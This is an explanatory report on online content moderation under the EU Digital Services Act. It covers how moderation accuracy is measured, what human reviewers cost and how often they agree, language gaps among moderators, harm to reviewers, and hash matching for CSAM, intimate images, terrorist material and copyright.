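# Automated and Human Content Moderation: Accuracy, Cost, Scale and Compliance with Liability Rules

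## Moderation decisions and how their accuracy is measured

Content moderation is the enforcement of rules about what people may post on an online platform. The rules come from both the law and the platform's own terms, and enforcement ranges from deleting a post to putting a warning label on it. Platforms moderate with software, reviewers (people, paid or volunteer, who decide whether a post breaks a rule), or both.

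The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to file a record of each restriction they place on users' content in a public register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In September 2026 the database showed 3.8 billion records from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Two of the three most common grounds for restriction concerned products and consumer information, so the total covers marketplaces as well as social media.

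Moderation mistakes matter legally because liability rules, the laws that make a platform answerable for users' posts or for how it handles them, penalize missed violations. Some of these laws also discourage wrongful removals by requiring the platform to explain each removal and hear complaints about it.

### From upload to appeal

When a user or an automated account uploads a post that insults a religious minority, software may check it. Hash matching, which compares a compact fingerprint of an upload with fingerprints of material already judged illegal, would find no match because the sentence is new. A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, would give the post a score for hate speech. If software doesn't flag the post, another user may report it, or a "trusted flagger" may, which is an organisation officially recognised as an expert in illegal content. These are all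 forms of detection, which only identifies the post as a candidate for moderation.

A person or an automated system must then decide whether the post breaks the rule. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes how platforms have used hate speech classifiers to send posts with moderately high scores to a human reviewer and automatically remove only those with very high scores. The score above which a system acts is called a threshold, and one classifier can have several. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said in January 2025 that it had also started using large language models to provide a second opinion on some posts before acting.

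If the decision goes against the post, the platform chooses an action. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical specification for the EU register, lists removal, disabled access, demotion, age restriction, labelling and limits on interaction, along with measures against the user's payments or account. Software can both choose the action and carry it out. For example, a classifier for graphic material can add a warning screen that users must click through.

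Providers must then send the user a "statement of reasons" whenever they remove or restrict the user's content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 17 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the statement to include, where applicable, information on any use of software to find the post or make the decision. The wording can come from a template or a reviewer.

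Finally, the user can complain to the platform and take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body. A person who reported the post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Software can sort these complaints or score the post again, and a reviewer can reread it.

### What "automated" covers

A platform that describes its moderation as automated may mean that software detects posts, decides what to do about them, or both. In the EU register, platforms must state separately for each decision whether software detected the post and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. A post that a classifier finds and a reviewer removes has automated detection and a human decision.

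Platforms fill in these fields very differently. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed 630 million records that eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok fully automated its handling of 91% of cases. Pinterest marked 99% of its records as non-automated detection with a partially automated decision, nearly the reverse of the usual picture, in which machines find posts and people judge them. X marked nearly everything as not automated, even though it acted almost instantly, which is hard to reconcile with a person reading each post. The Commission's front page showed that 43% of decisions across the whole register were fully automated in September 2026, but that figure calls for some caution because platforms fill in the forms so differently.

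The distinction gets lost again in the summary reports that platforms publish. The template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has a column for measures taken "after detection with solely automated means", but the instruction for that column is to count measures taken "solely using automated means". A post that a classifier found and a reviewer removed fits the heading but not the instruction. This may partly explain why Pinterest reported very high levels of solely automated moderation in its summary while marking almost all its individual decisions as partially automated.

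Older public claims have the same problem. The digital-rights group EFF recalls that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told US senators that AI had flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material the company removed, before any person saw it. This figure describes only how Facebook detected the posts it removed. It does not measure how much such material stayed up or how many removals were mistakes.

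### Counting right and wrong decisions

Measuring mistakes starts from four counts. A true positive is a rule-breaking post that the system flags, and a false positive is a permitted post that it flags. A false negative is a rule-breaking post that the system misses, and a true negative is a permitted post that it leaves alone. Flagging can mean removing the post or only sending it to a reviewer.

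Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 0.29% are hateful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports that share as the average across eight languages in one day of Twitter posts. Suppose also that a system flags 95% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, two rates invented for this example.

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
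|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,755 (true positives, TP) | 9,971 (false positives, FP) | 12,726 |
| Not flagged | 145 (false negatives, FN) | 987,129 (true negatives, TN) | 987,274 |
| Total | 2,900 | 997,100 | 1,000,000 |

The standard measures all come from this table:

- **Prevalence**, the share of posts that break the rule: (TP + FN) / all posts = 0.29%.
- **Recall**, the share of violations that the system flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 2,755 / 2,900 = 95%.
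- **False positive rate**, the share of permitted posts that the system flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 9,971 / 997,100 = 1%.
- **Precision**, the share of flagged posts that really are violations: TP / (TP + FP) = 2,755 / 12,726, or about 22%.
- **F1 score**, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.35.
- **Accuracy**, the share of all posts that the system classifies correctly: (TP + TN) / all posts, or about 98.99%.

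Precision is so low because permitted posts outnumber hateful ones by about 344 to one, so 1% of the permitted posts is a much bigger number than 95% of the hateful ones. Writing p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Precision therefore depends on both the system and where a platform uses it. If 10% of posts were hateful, as might happen in a test set that researchers have filled with hateful examples, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 91%. If prevalence were 0.23%, Tonneau and colleagues' estimate when they weight languages by their volume of tweets, precision would be 18%. To reach 90% precision at the original prevalence without losing recall, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 3,300 permitted posts.

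Accuracy is even more misleading when violations are rare. A system that removes nothing finds no hateful posts and has an F1 score of zero, but it classifies all 997,100 permitted posts correctly and is 99.71% accurate, which is higher than the system in the table. Rare violations also explain how Facebook could report an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52, in the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. Kayyali warns that a company claiming a classifier is "99% accurate" could be referring to accuracy, precision or recall. For the system in the table, those three numbers are 99%, 22% and 95%.

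Platforms usually trade one kind of error for another by moving the threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer posts, which generally raises precision and lowers recall. When Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down, the company accepted more missed violations in return for fewer wrongful removals. The results of moving the threshold depend on how well the scores separate violating posts from permitted ones. For hate speech on Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall.

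Whether 22% precision is tolerable depends on what happens to flagged posts. If human reviewers check them, they have to read only 12,726 posts, about 1.3% of the total, and more than one in five of those is hateful. If the system deletes them automatically, the platform loses 9,971 permitted posts along with 2,755 hateful ones.

### Who decides what counts as an error

All of these formulas assume that somebody knows which posts break the rule. In practice, an evaluator gets a second judgment, usually from people with more time or better instructions, and treats this reference judgment as correct. It is fairly reliable for deciding whether an upload is a copy of a known image, but much less so for deciding whether a sentence is hateful.

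Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, with guidelines based on Twitter's own policy, and used the majority label. Agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. When a classifier's label differs from the majority label on a tweet the annotators disagreed about, it may well match one annotator's label, but it is still counted as an error in the table.

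The rarity of hateful posts makes this worse. If annotators recognised every hateful post in the example but also mislabelled one permitted post in a thousand, they would add 997 posts to the 2,900 real ones, and about a quarter of the posts labelled hateful would be wrong. Tonneau's team guarded against such errors by having the lead author check every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful. This is sensible, though it gives one person's judgement a lot of weight.

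More annotators won't help if the dispute is about the rule itself. Kayyali gives the example of "shaheed", an Arabic word with several meanings, often translated as "martyr". Meta told its Oversight Board, the body that reviews its moderation decisions, that this was the most moderated word on its platforms. Advocates from Arabic-speaking countries had complained for years that the company removed it too readily. The same removal can count as a true positive under Meta's rule and a false positive by the advocates' standard.

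Huang (2025), in *Content moderation by LLM*, argues that accuracy is misleading because it fails to separate easy cases from hard ones. This seems right, since most of the 987,129 true negatives in the example are presumably posts that nobody would dispute, and they dominate the accuracy figure. Huang would judge easy cases by accuracy, speed and transparency, and hard cases by the quality of the reasons given and by users' chance to take part. But a platform would still have to sort the easy cases from the hard ones, and someone would have to check how often it sorts them wrongly.

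The European Commission's reporting regulation requires accuracy, precision and recall, but its instructions for those rows contain no formulas and no standard for what counts as a correct decision. Platforms must justify their choice of indicator in a free-text column. The instructions also refer to all three measures "for automatically removed content", but recall can't be calculated from removed posts alone because it also depends on the violations a system missed. Accuracy calculated on removed posts alone is the same as precision. Outsiders can't use the public register to judge for themselves whether decisions were correct because, as the Commission notes, it doesn't contain the moderated posts.

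Appeals are a skewed sample for measuring accuracy, even though each one produces a second decision. Many users never contest a removal, and a violation that nobody reported can't lead to an appeal.

### Errors per post, per removal and per view

Even with an agreed reference, an error rate depends on its denominator. If the system in the example removes everything it flags, it wrongly removes 9,971 posts, which is 1% of all permitted posts but 78% of the posts it removes.

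Public debate often quotes error rates without saying what they are a percentage of. EFF, summarizing documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook, wrote that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This more plausibly means that 77% of some set of deletions were wrong, which would be a precision of 23%, than that Facebook deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, which is very hard to believe. The error rate of 10–20% that, according to Kayyali, platforms have often cited for automated moderation is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that one or two in every ten removals were mistaken, or that 100,000 to 200,000 of every million permitted posts were wrongly flagged.

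Counting views instead of posts also changes the result, because a few posts get most of the attention. Suppose one of the 2,900 hateful posts would attract 300,000 views and the others 100 each, and the system misses the popular post along with 144 others. Recall is still 95% per post, but the system prevents only about 47% of the views, even if it removes the posts it catches immediately. If it removes them after half their views, it prevents only 23%. Tonneau and colleagues had no view counts, so they used likes, replies and reposts in the first ten minutes as a stand-in.

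Wrongful removals are harder to weigh by audience size, because the platform can only estimate how many people would have read a post it removed. Taking down a permitted post that thousands of people would have read does more damage than taking down one that nobody would have opened.

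## Human review: speed, agreement and cost

Evaluators identify software's errors by comparing its decisions with human judgments, and platforms rely on people for decisions they don't trust software to make. Both uses depend on how fast reviewers work and how often they agree with each other.

### A reviewer's day

According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), a Facebook reviewer's queue contains user reports and posts flagged by software. Software also orders the queue by how severe a post looks, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. The reviewer judges each post against the written policy and labels any rule it breaks. Some reviewers have a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations in their region. Meta trains its classifiers on these labels, so they may learn any mistake that reviewers keep making.

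Reviewers often specialise in a region or a policy area. Meta sends nudity and other material that needs no language skills to a global pool of about 4,600 people.

Reports of illegal content take longer because reviewers may have to check a post against the law as well as the company's rules. According to X's EU transparency report, its reviewers check the company's rules first and then, if the post breaks none, local law. If the post isn't plainly illegal, the reviewer can ask for a second or third opinion. Hard cases go to policy or legal specialists and finally to the company's lawyers.

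New reviewers at X start with classroom training and then handle live cases under supervision. Auditors check these decisions, and trainers must go over any mistake with the reviewer the same day. The audits continue after training, and reviewers with recurring errors get refresher sessions. Meta re-reviews random samples of decisions by its reviewers and its software.

Meta and X both use contractors for some of this work. Meta says that outside firms help it cover more time zones and languages, and that its contracts with them set requirements for pay, benefits and psychological support. At X, the team that audits reviewers' decisions is also based at the contractor. Some platforms, such as Wikipedia and Reddit, leave much of the work to volunteers.

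Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that a reviewer at a large platform processes 600 to 800 items a day. If reviewers spend six hours of an eight-hour shift reviewing, they have an average of 27 to 36 seconds per item, counting both obvious spam and posts that need thought.

### How many reviewers a platform needs

The number of people on duty follows from three quantities:

reviewers needed = items × seconds per item ÷ productive seconds per shift

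Tonneau and colleagues studied one day of Twitter in September 2022, which contained 375 million public tweets. If each reviewer spent 10 seconds per tweet and worked six productive hours (21,600 seconds) per shift, reading them all in one shift would take about 174,000 reviewers (375,000,000 × 10 ÷ 21,600). Ten seconds is optimistic, and at 27 to 36 seconds per tweet the number rises to between 469,000 and 625,000.

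Some of this reading would be redundant because the 375 million tweets include retweets. Tonneau and colleagues' estimates of the number and share of hateful tweets imply roughly 180 million original tweets that day. Reading only the originals, at 10 seconds each, would take about 83,000 people.

Keeping 174,000 reviewers on duty every day means employing about 264,000, because someone who works five days a week for 48 weeks covers 240 of the year's 365 days. X counted 1,275 people in content moderation worldwide. Meta has about 40,000 people working on safety and security of all kinds.

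The wages would also be unaffordable. At $20 an hour for an eight-hour shift, 174,000 reviewers would cost about $10.1 billion a year, twice Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

A large platform can therefore have people review only the posts that software or users flag. The system in the earlier example flagged 12,726 of a million posts. At 27 to 36 seconds per post, checking those would take 16 to 21 reviewers a day, while checking the whole million would take 1,250 to 1,667. Video is much slower to review. Someone watching ten-minute videos in full can finish only 36 in a shift.

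### How often reviewers agree

Raw agreement is a poor guide when violations are rare, because two reviewers who hardly ever flag anything will agree on almost every post. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers, and Fleiss' kappa measures it among larger groups. Agreement among Tonneau and colleagues' annotators varied a lot with the question.

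| Question | Reviewers per tweet | Average kappa across eight languages | Lowest and highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it adult content? | 3 | 0.71 | 0.56 (English), 0.92 (Turkish) |
| If hateful, is it violent? | 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 (Spanish), 0.79 (Indonesian) |
| Is it hateful, offensive or neutral? | 3 | 0.47 | 0.36 (Spanish), 0.65 (Turkish) |
| Is it a scam? | 3 | 0.25 | 0.13 (Indonesian), 0.39 (Arabic) |

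The figures for violent hate come from only 84 to 314 tweets per language, so they are rough. The order is still plausible, because people can usually recognise explicit sexual material or a direct threat from the text alone, while a scam may look like an ordinary advertisement to anyone who doesn't know the seller.

The scam figure is low even though reviewers gave the same answer about scams more than 97% of the time. This can happen when scams are rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 200 of 10,000 tweets as scams, but only 50 of the tweets are the same, so when one reviewer calls a tweet a scam, the other agrees one time in four. They still agree on 9,700 tweets, or 97%, but chance alone would produce about 96% agreement, so kappa is only 0.23.

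Disagreement like this limits the score any system can reach. If an evaluator takes the first reviewer's labels as correct, the second reviewer has 25% precision, 25% recall and an F1 score of 0.25. A classifier with the same score would look poor, even though it did as well as a trained reviewer.

A system could do better by predicting both reviewers, but it gives only one answer per tweet, so it must contradict one of them whenever they disagree, which happens on 300 tweets. Even with both sets of labels in advance, the highest average F1 score it could achieve against the two reviewers is 0.73, by flagging all 350 tweets that either reviewer marked. It would then have perfect recall and 57% precision against each reviewer's labels. More generally, if two reviewers disagree on a share d of posts, a system's error rate, averaged over their two sets of labels, is at least d/2.

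### What a second and third opinion buy

Evaluators and platforms can get more consistent labels by asking several people to review each item and taking the majority view. If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, but the review takes three times the labour.

In practice, reviewers tend to get the same posts wrong. Suppose they are always right about 80% of posts and can only guess on the other 20%. Each reviewer is then right 90% of the time, but so is a majority of three, so the two extra reviews don't improve accuracy. Real cases presumably fall between this extreme and fully independent errors. Extra reviews help catch slips of attention, but to settle an ambiguous rule, a platform has to rewrite it or train people to read it the same way, as X tries to do in "calibration" sessions where reviewers discuss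 recent cases.

On a yes-or-no question, a platform can save money by calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, because the majority verdict is the same as if all three had reviewed every post. If reviewers are independent and each is right 90% of the time, the first two disagree on 18% of posts, so the average is 2.18 reviews per post.

Tonneau and colleagues estimated the cost of assigning one or three reviewers to each tweet in a simulation of hate speech review in eight languages. Preventing 80% of the early engagement with hateful tweets required 7,222 full-time positions and 2.6% of Twitter's 2021 revenue with one reviewer per tweet, and 21,665 positions and 7.9% of revenue with three. The simulation assumes that reviewers correctly handle every hateful tweet they see, so it includes the cost of extra reviewers but not any improvement in accuracy. The researchers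 chose three as a cautious assumption and note that large platforms often use only one.

### Wages and cost per decision

In 2019 Facebook set minimum hourly pay for its US contract reviewers at $22 in San Francisco, New York and Washington, $20 in Seattle and $18 in cheaper cities such as Phoenix. Tonneau and colleagues cite later salary surveys that put the US average between $19 and $28.

At $20 an hour, an eight-hour shift costs $160, so a reviewer who handles 600 to 800 items per shift costs 20 to 27 cents per decision. Three reviews of a post would cost 60 to 80 cents. These figures cover only wages, not management, training, software or a contractor's margin.

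Pay is lower in many of the places where platforms could hire. Tonneau and colleagues estimated wages for other languages by calculating how much money would buy as much locally as $20 buys in the United States. The results were $15.15 in Germany, $10.94 in Mexico and $4.53 in Egypt. At the Egyptian rate, a decision costs about 5 or 6 cents. These are calculated equivalents, not recorded wages, but they show why a review team's cost depends so much on its location.

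### Reviewers by language

The DSA requires very large platforms to publish details of their moderation teams' qualifications and languages every six months, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Meta's figures below cover Facebook and Instagram together for the first half of 2025. X's figures count each person once, under a primary language. They come from a report that predates the first reports in the EU's common format.

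| Language | Meta | X |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 15 |
| Portuguese | 2,154 | 5 |
| German | 635 | 69 |
| French | 606 | 67 |
| Italian | 343 | 1 |
| English | 310 | 1,117 |
| Polish | 135 | 0 |
| Danish | 23 | 0 |
| Estonian | 3 | 0 |
| Latvian | 3 | 0 |
| Maltese | 1 | 0 |
| Irish | 0 | 0 |

Nearly two-thirds of Meta's 7,932 reviewers for EU languages work in Spanish or Portuguese. Meta uses these teams for global coverage, so their size is a poor measure of staffing for Spain and Portugal. German and Polish allow a cleaner comparison. Meta had about 17 German-language reviewers per million Facebook users in Germany and Austria, but only five or six Polish-language reviewers per million users in Poland. Both groups also covered Instagram.

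These ratios don't show the practical problems of very small teams. One Maltese speaker can't cover nights, weekends and holidays, and has no teammate who speaks the language to give a second opinion or audit their decisions.

The gaps extend beyond these two companies. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compared eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025 and found none that covered all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators. Snapchat had 21 per million Danish users, TikTok seven, Facebook and Instagram six between them, and YouTube three. Outside Europe the differences can be larger. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* reports that languages of the Global South received on average 55% of English's moderator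 allocation on YouTube, but only 7.5% on Twitter.

The total number of EU moderators has fallen at both TikTok and Meta. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) gave TikTok's total as 6,354 in the first half of 2024, and Social Media Today put it at 3,738 in the first half of 2026. According to Social Media Today, Meta's total fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two most recent reports. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) described layoffs of hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain while the platforms shifted some of the work elsewhere.

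All of these counts come from the platforms, and Trujillo and colleagues found data problems in all eight reports they examined for late 2025. X's older report has one too, since its breakdown of staff by years in their current role adds up to 1,329 people, not 1,275. About a third of the staff in that breakdown had been in their role for less than a year, which could reflect high turnover, recent hiring or internal transfers.

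### Harm to reviewers and its legal cost

Some reviewers spend their shifts looking at killings, child abuse and self-harm. Meta says it gives them access to counselling and a 24-hour support programme, and X requires them to attend sessions on resilience and vicarious trauma. Neither company's description of this support includes the number of reviewers who become ill.

In *Scola v. Facebook*, filed in California in 2018, a former contract reviewer said the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle the case, which covered more than 10,000 current and former US reviewers. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. The company also agreed to improve working conditions, including through better access to counselling and tools that mute videos by default.

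The settlement comes to less than $5,200 per person before legal fees, or about six and a half weeks of full-time pay at $20 an hour. Even if everyone covered had worked for only a year, it would have added at most an eighth to their wages. This doesn't change the platform's cost of human review very much, though it may be far less than a lasting illness costs the person who has it.

More detailed medical evidence comes from Kenya, where in 2024 lawyers for former Facebook reviewers suing Meta and its local contractor filed reports diagnosing PTSD in more than 140 of them. The doctor examined them individually, which is stronger evidence than a questionnaire. But all of them were claimants and there was no comparison group, so the diagnoses don't show how common PTSD is among reviewers generally. They also don't show how much of the harm came from the images rather than from low pay or losing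 the job. To separate these effects, researchers would need to assess new recruits before their first shift and follow them over time, ideally with the employer assigning them at random to more or less disturbing queues.

### Context, attention and delay

The best argument for paying these costs is that people can use context that isn't in the post. An Arabic speaker can often tell whether "shaheed" honours an attacker, mourns a relative or is somebody's name. Local knowledge seems to help too. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, reviewers sorting English tweets from around the world into hateful, offensive and neutral had a kappa of 0.42. When separate teams each sorted tweets from one country, kappa was 0.64 for the United States, 0.63 for India, 0.53 for Nigeria and 0.51 for Kenya. Different people read different tweets in each sample, so local knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Local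 knowledge also didn't help with everything, since the Nigerian and Kenyan teams agreed less about adult content than the worldwide English team did.

Human reviewers can also explain a decision to an auditor, say when they are unsure and refer the case to a lawyer. X says it gives the relevant reviewers the lessons from cases that reach its lawyers. But at 30 seconds per item, reviewers probably record little more than a policy label for most decisions.

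Attention is harder to guarantee because violations are rare. Someone reading 700 randomly chosen tweets a day would see about two hateful ones, and could easily miss them. Tonneau et al. checked for this by hiding four known violations in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sending the whole batch back if the annotator missed any. Ranking the queue by machine also helps because reviewers see violations more often, but it exposes them to more disturbing material per hour.

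Human review is slow, mostly because posts wait in line. Meta processes all user notices of illegal content by hand, except duplicates, which get the original decision. In the first half of 2025, its median time to act on a notice was 9.2 hours, or 8.4 hours for notices from trusted flaggers. Orders from national authorities to act against illegal content took 16.2 hours. If a typical item needs less than a minute of a reviewer's time, nearly all of the delay is queueing, except for difficult cases that go to specialists. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait, but a fast-spreading post may reach most of its audience within nine hours.

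## Matching copies of known illegal material

Hash matching finds copies of material that a reviewer has already judged, so nobody needs to judge it again. It works at any hour and in any country, which avoids the queues and language gaps of human review. Platforms use it mainly against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but also against terrorist material, intimate images shared without consent and copyright infringement.

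### From a confirmed image to a match

For CSAM, the process has four steps:

1. An analyst looks at an image and confirms that it is illegal. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, labelled more than 10.6 million files in 2023, according to Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024). Ofcom is the UK's online safety regulator.
2. Software computes the image's hash, a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint.
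3. The organisation adds the hash to a database that platforms can use. They receive only hashes, so nobody has to send them the illegal images.
4. Each platform computes the hash of every new upload and looks for it in the database. If it finds a match, it can block the upload, send it to a reviewer or report the user. US law requires platforms to report apparent CSAM they find to NCMEC.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

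An exact hash, such as MD5, changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. Two different files almost never share a hash by accident, so a match is very reliable. But people often alter images slightly when they share them, for example by adding a watermark or saving them in another format. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's hashing tools, calls exact hashes "completely useless" for finding these near-copies.

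A perceptual hash instead describes what the image looks like. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool for CSAM, starts by turning the image grey and shrinking it to 400 by 400 pixels, as *Do You See What I See?* (2022) explains. This removes most differences in colour and size. PDQ, which Facebook released as open-source software in 2019, reduces the image to a 16-by-16 grid of numbers describing its broad patterns of light and dark. Each number above the grid's median becomes a 1 and each number below it becomes a 0, giving a 256-bit hash.

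Software then counts the bits that differ between two hashes. This count is the distance between them. Here is an invented example with only 16 bits:

| Image | Hash | Distance from the known image |
|---|---|---|
| Known illegal image | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
| Resized copy | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | 1 |
| Copy with a caption added | 1001 0011 1100 0101 | 3 |
| Unrelated beach photo | 1010 0110 1010 0100 | 4 |
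| Unrelated photo of a car | 0110 1011 0010 1100 | 9 |

The match threshold is the largest distance that counts as a match. At a threshold of 1, the system finds only the resized copy. At 3 it finds both copies, and at 4 it also flags the beach photo. Raising this threshold therefore results in more flagged images, whereas raising a classifier's threshold results in fewer.

Sixteen bits are far too few in practice, because about 1% of all possible 16-bit hashes (697 of 65,536) are within three bits of any given one. Accidental matches are much rarer with 256 bits, but more common than they would be if hashes were random, because photos with similar layouts tend to have similar hashes. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) set PDQ's threshold at 32.5% of the bits (83 of 256), and PDQ wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images. The paper chose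 this loose threshold to show the trade-off.

### Tiny error rates and billions of uploads

Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, or about one in 370,000, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). The table below shows how precision at this prevalence depends on the false positive rate, assuming that 26,000 of the flagged items are real copies.

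| False positive rate | False matches in 9.6 billion items | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion | 0.2 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 | 99.96% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9,600 | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 96 million | 0.03% |

The first rate is the one usually quoted for PhotoDNA. The Commission takes it from 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop the tool. The Commission doesn't specify whether the rate applies to each upload or to each comparison between an upload and a database entry. With 10 million hashes in the database, one error per 50 billion comparisons could mean one false match per 5,000 uploads. Microsoft would then have had nearly two million false matches in 2024, so the rate more plausibly applies to uploads.

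Google's results give a more direct measure of precision. Its reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items that hash matching flagged in 2023 (1.14%) and 10 of 1,834 in 2024 (0.54%). Precision was about 99% or better, which is very high for content moderation. But at one error per 50 billion uploads, Google would have had to scan about 500 billion items to get ten false matches. Google didn't publish how many items it scanned. It may have used different tools or a looser threshold, and some of the rejected items may have been true copies of images that didn't belong in the database.

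Meta measured its errors by counting successful appeals. In 2024 it reversed its decision on about 1,800 of the 1.5 million items it had acted on as CSAM in the EU, or 0.12%, down from 0.32% in 2023. These rates cover all its detection tools and exclude mistakes that users didn't appeal. About 76,900 items were under appeal in 2024, so roughly 2% of appeals succeeded.

Police figures can't be used as an error rate. Denmark received 10,918 reports of online child sexual abuse in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, but a correct report may not lead to a new case. Sweden told the Commission that several reports can concern the same user and that some describe material that isn't criminal under Swedish law.

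### When a person confirms the match

A false match can lead police to investigate an innocent person. Levy and Robinson's *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) notes that people usually check matches before a platform reports them. This check also guards against wrong entries in the database, which would otherwise cause the same mistake on every platform that used it.

Human review of matches costs little when matches are rare. At the earlier rate of 600 to 800 items per shift, reviewing all 26,000 items Microsoft identified would take 33 to 43 shifts and cost less than $7,000 in US wages. The stronger reasons to limit review are that it delays removal and that nearly every item reviewers see shows a child being abused.

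Ofcom therefore lets platforms check only some of the matches. It suggests prioritizing hashes that have never matched before on the service and those that have produced a false match. Platforms should also check random samples, with more attention to matches close to the threshold, and review a larger share if the number of matches suddenly rises.

Software can also do some of the checking. An exact hash can confirm that a perceptual match is an identical file, or a second perceptual hash can test the result of the first. If two tools each wrongly flagged one harmless image in 100,000 and their errors were independent, both would flag the same harmless image only once in 10 billion. In practice, both may well wrongly flag a harmless image that looks very similar to a known one.

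### Intimate images and terrorist material

CSAM suits hash matching because it is illegal almost regardless of who posts it or why. The legality of an intimate image of an adult may depend on whether that person agreed to share it, but the image's hash is the same either way.

StopNCII.org, a service run by the UK charity SWGfL, deals with this by letting the person in the image decide whether to have it blocked. They create a hash of the image on their own device and submit only the hash. Participating platforms then block matching uploads. This can work even if nobody has posted the image yet.

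The privacy protection also prevents anyone at the database from checking what the hash represents, so someone could submit the hash of an ordinary photo or a news picture they wanted to suppress. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, respondents to Ofcom's consultation worried that unverified hashes would flag images that weren't intimate. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends more human review when a database contains unverified hashes, unless other technology can verify the content. A reviewer can see whether the picture is intimate, but usually can't tell from it whether the person consented.

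StopNCII also can't help people who don't have a copy of the image. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, a campaigner named Zoe says the measures don't cover women who have experienced drug-facilitated rape, and describes women searching the internet for pictures of themselves.

Platforms share hashes of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Matching this material poses a different problem, because a video of an attack can be propaganda on one account and evidence of a crime on another. The software can establish that both posts contain the same video, but someone has to read the caption and look at the account to tell the two uses apart.

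### Copyright and Content ID

YouTube's Content ID applies the same idea to music and video. Rights holders supply reference files, and software compares uploads with them. When it finds a match, the rights holder can have the video blocked, collect its advertising revenue or just track its views. Rights holders chose the revenue for more than 90% of claims in 2025, so most claims left the video online.

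YouTube's Content ID system handled 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67% of the disputes. About 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total, therefore ended in the uploader's favour at the dispute stage.

That figure is a poor estimate of the error rate. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant, not a neutral judge, reviews the dispute first and has 30 days to respond. If the claimant doesn't answer, the claim expires and counts as a win for the uploader, even if it was valid, which can make the estimate too high. The figure may also miss errors because many people with a good case may never dispute a claim, especially if their video earns little.

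An independent audit suggests that many errors are never disputed. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert privately uploaded several thousand videos and compared Content ID's response with the copyright status of the works. The system flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. These rates apply to the test videos, so they don't imply that 45% of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims were wrong.

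The researchers describe the matching technology as advanced and blame many of the errors on the rules for using it. They attribute the wrongful flags to "copyright trolls", who claim rights they don't have. Missed violations were more common for independent labels than for major ones, mainly, the researchers say, because YouTube restricts access to Content ID. Only 7,626 rights holders had access in 2025. The software can therefore identify a song correctly and still enforce a false claim to own it, or miss an infringement because the owner never supplied a reference file.

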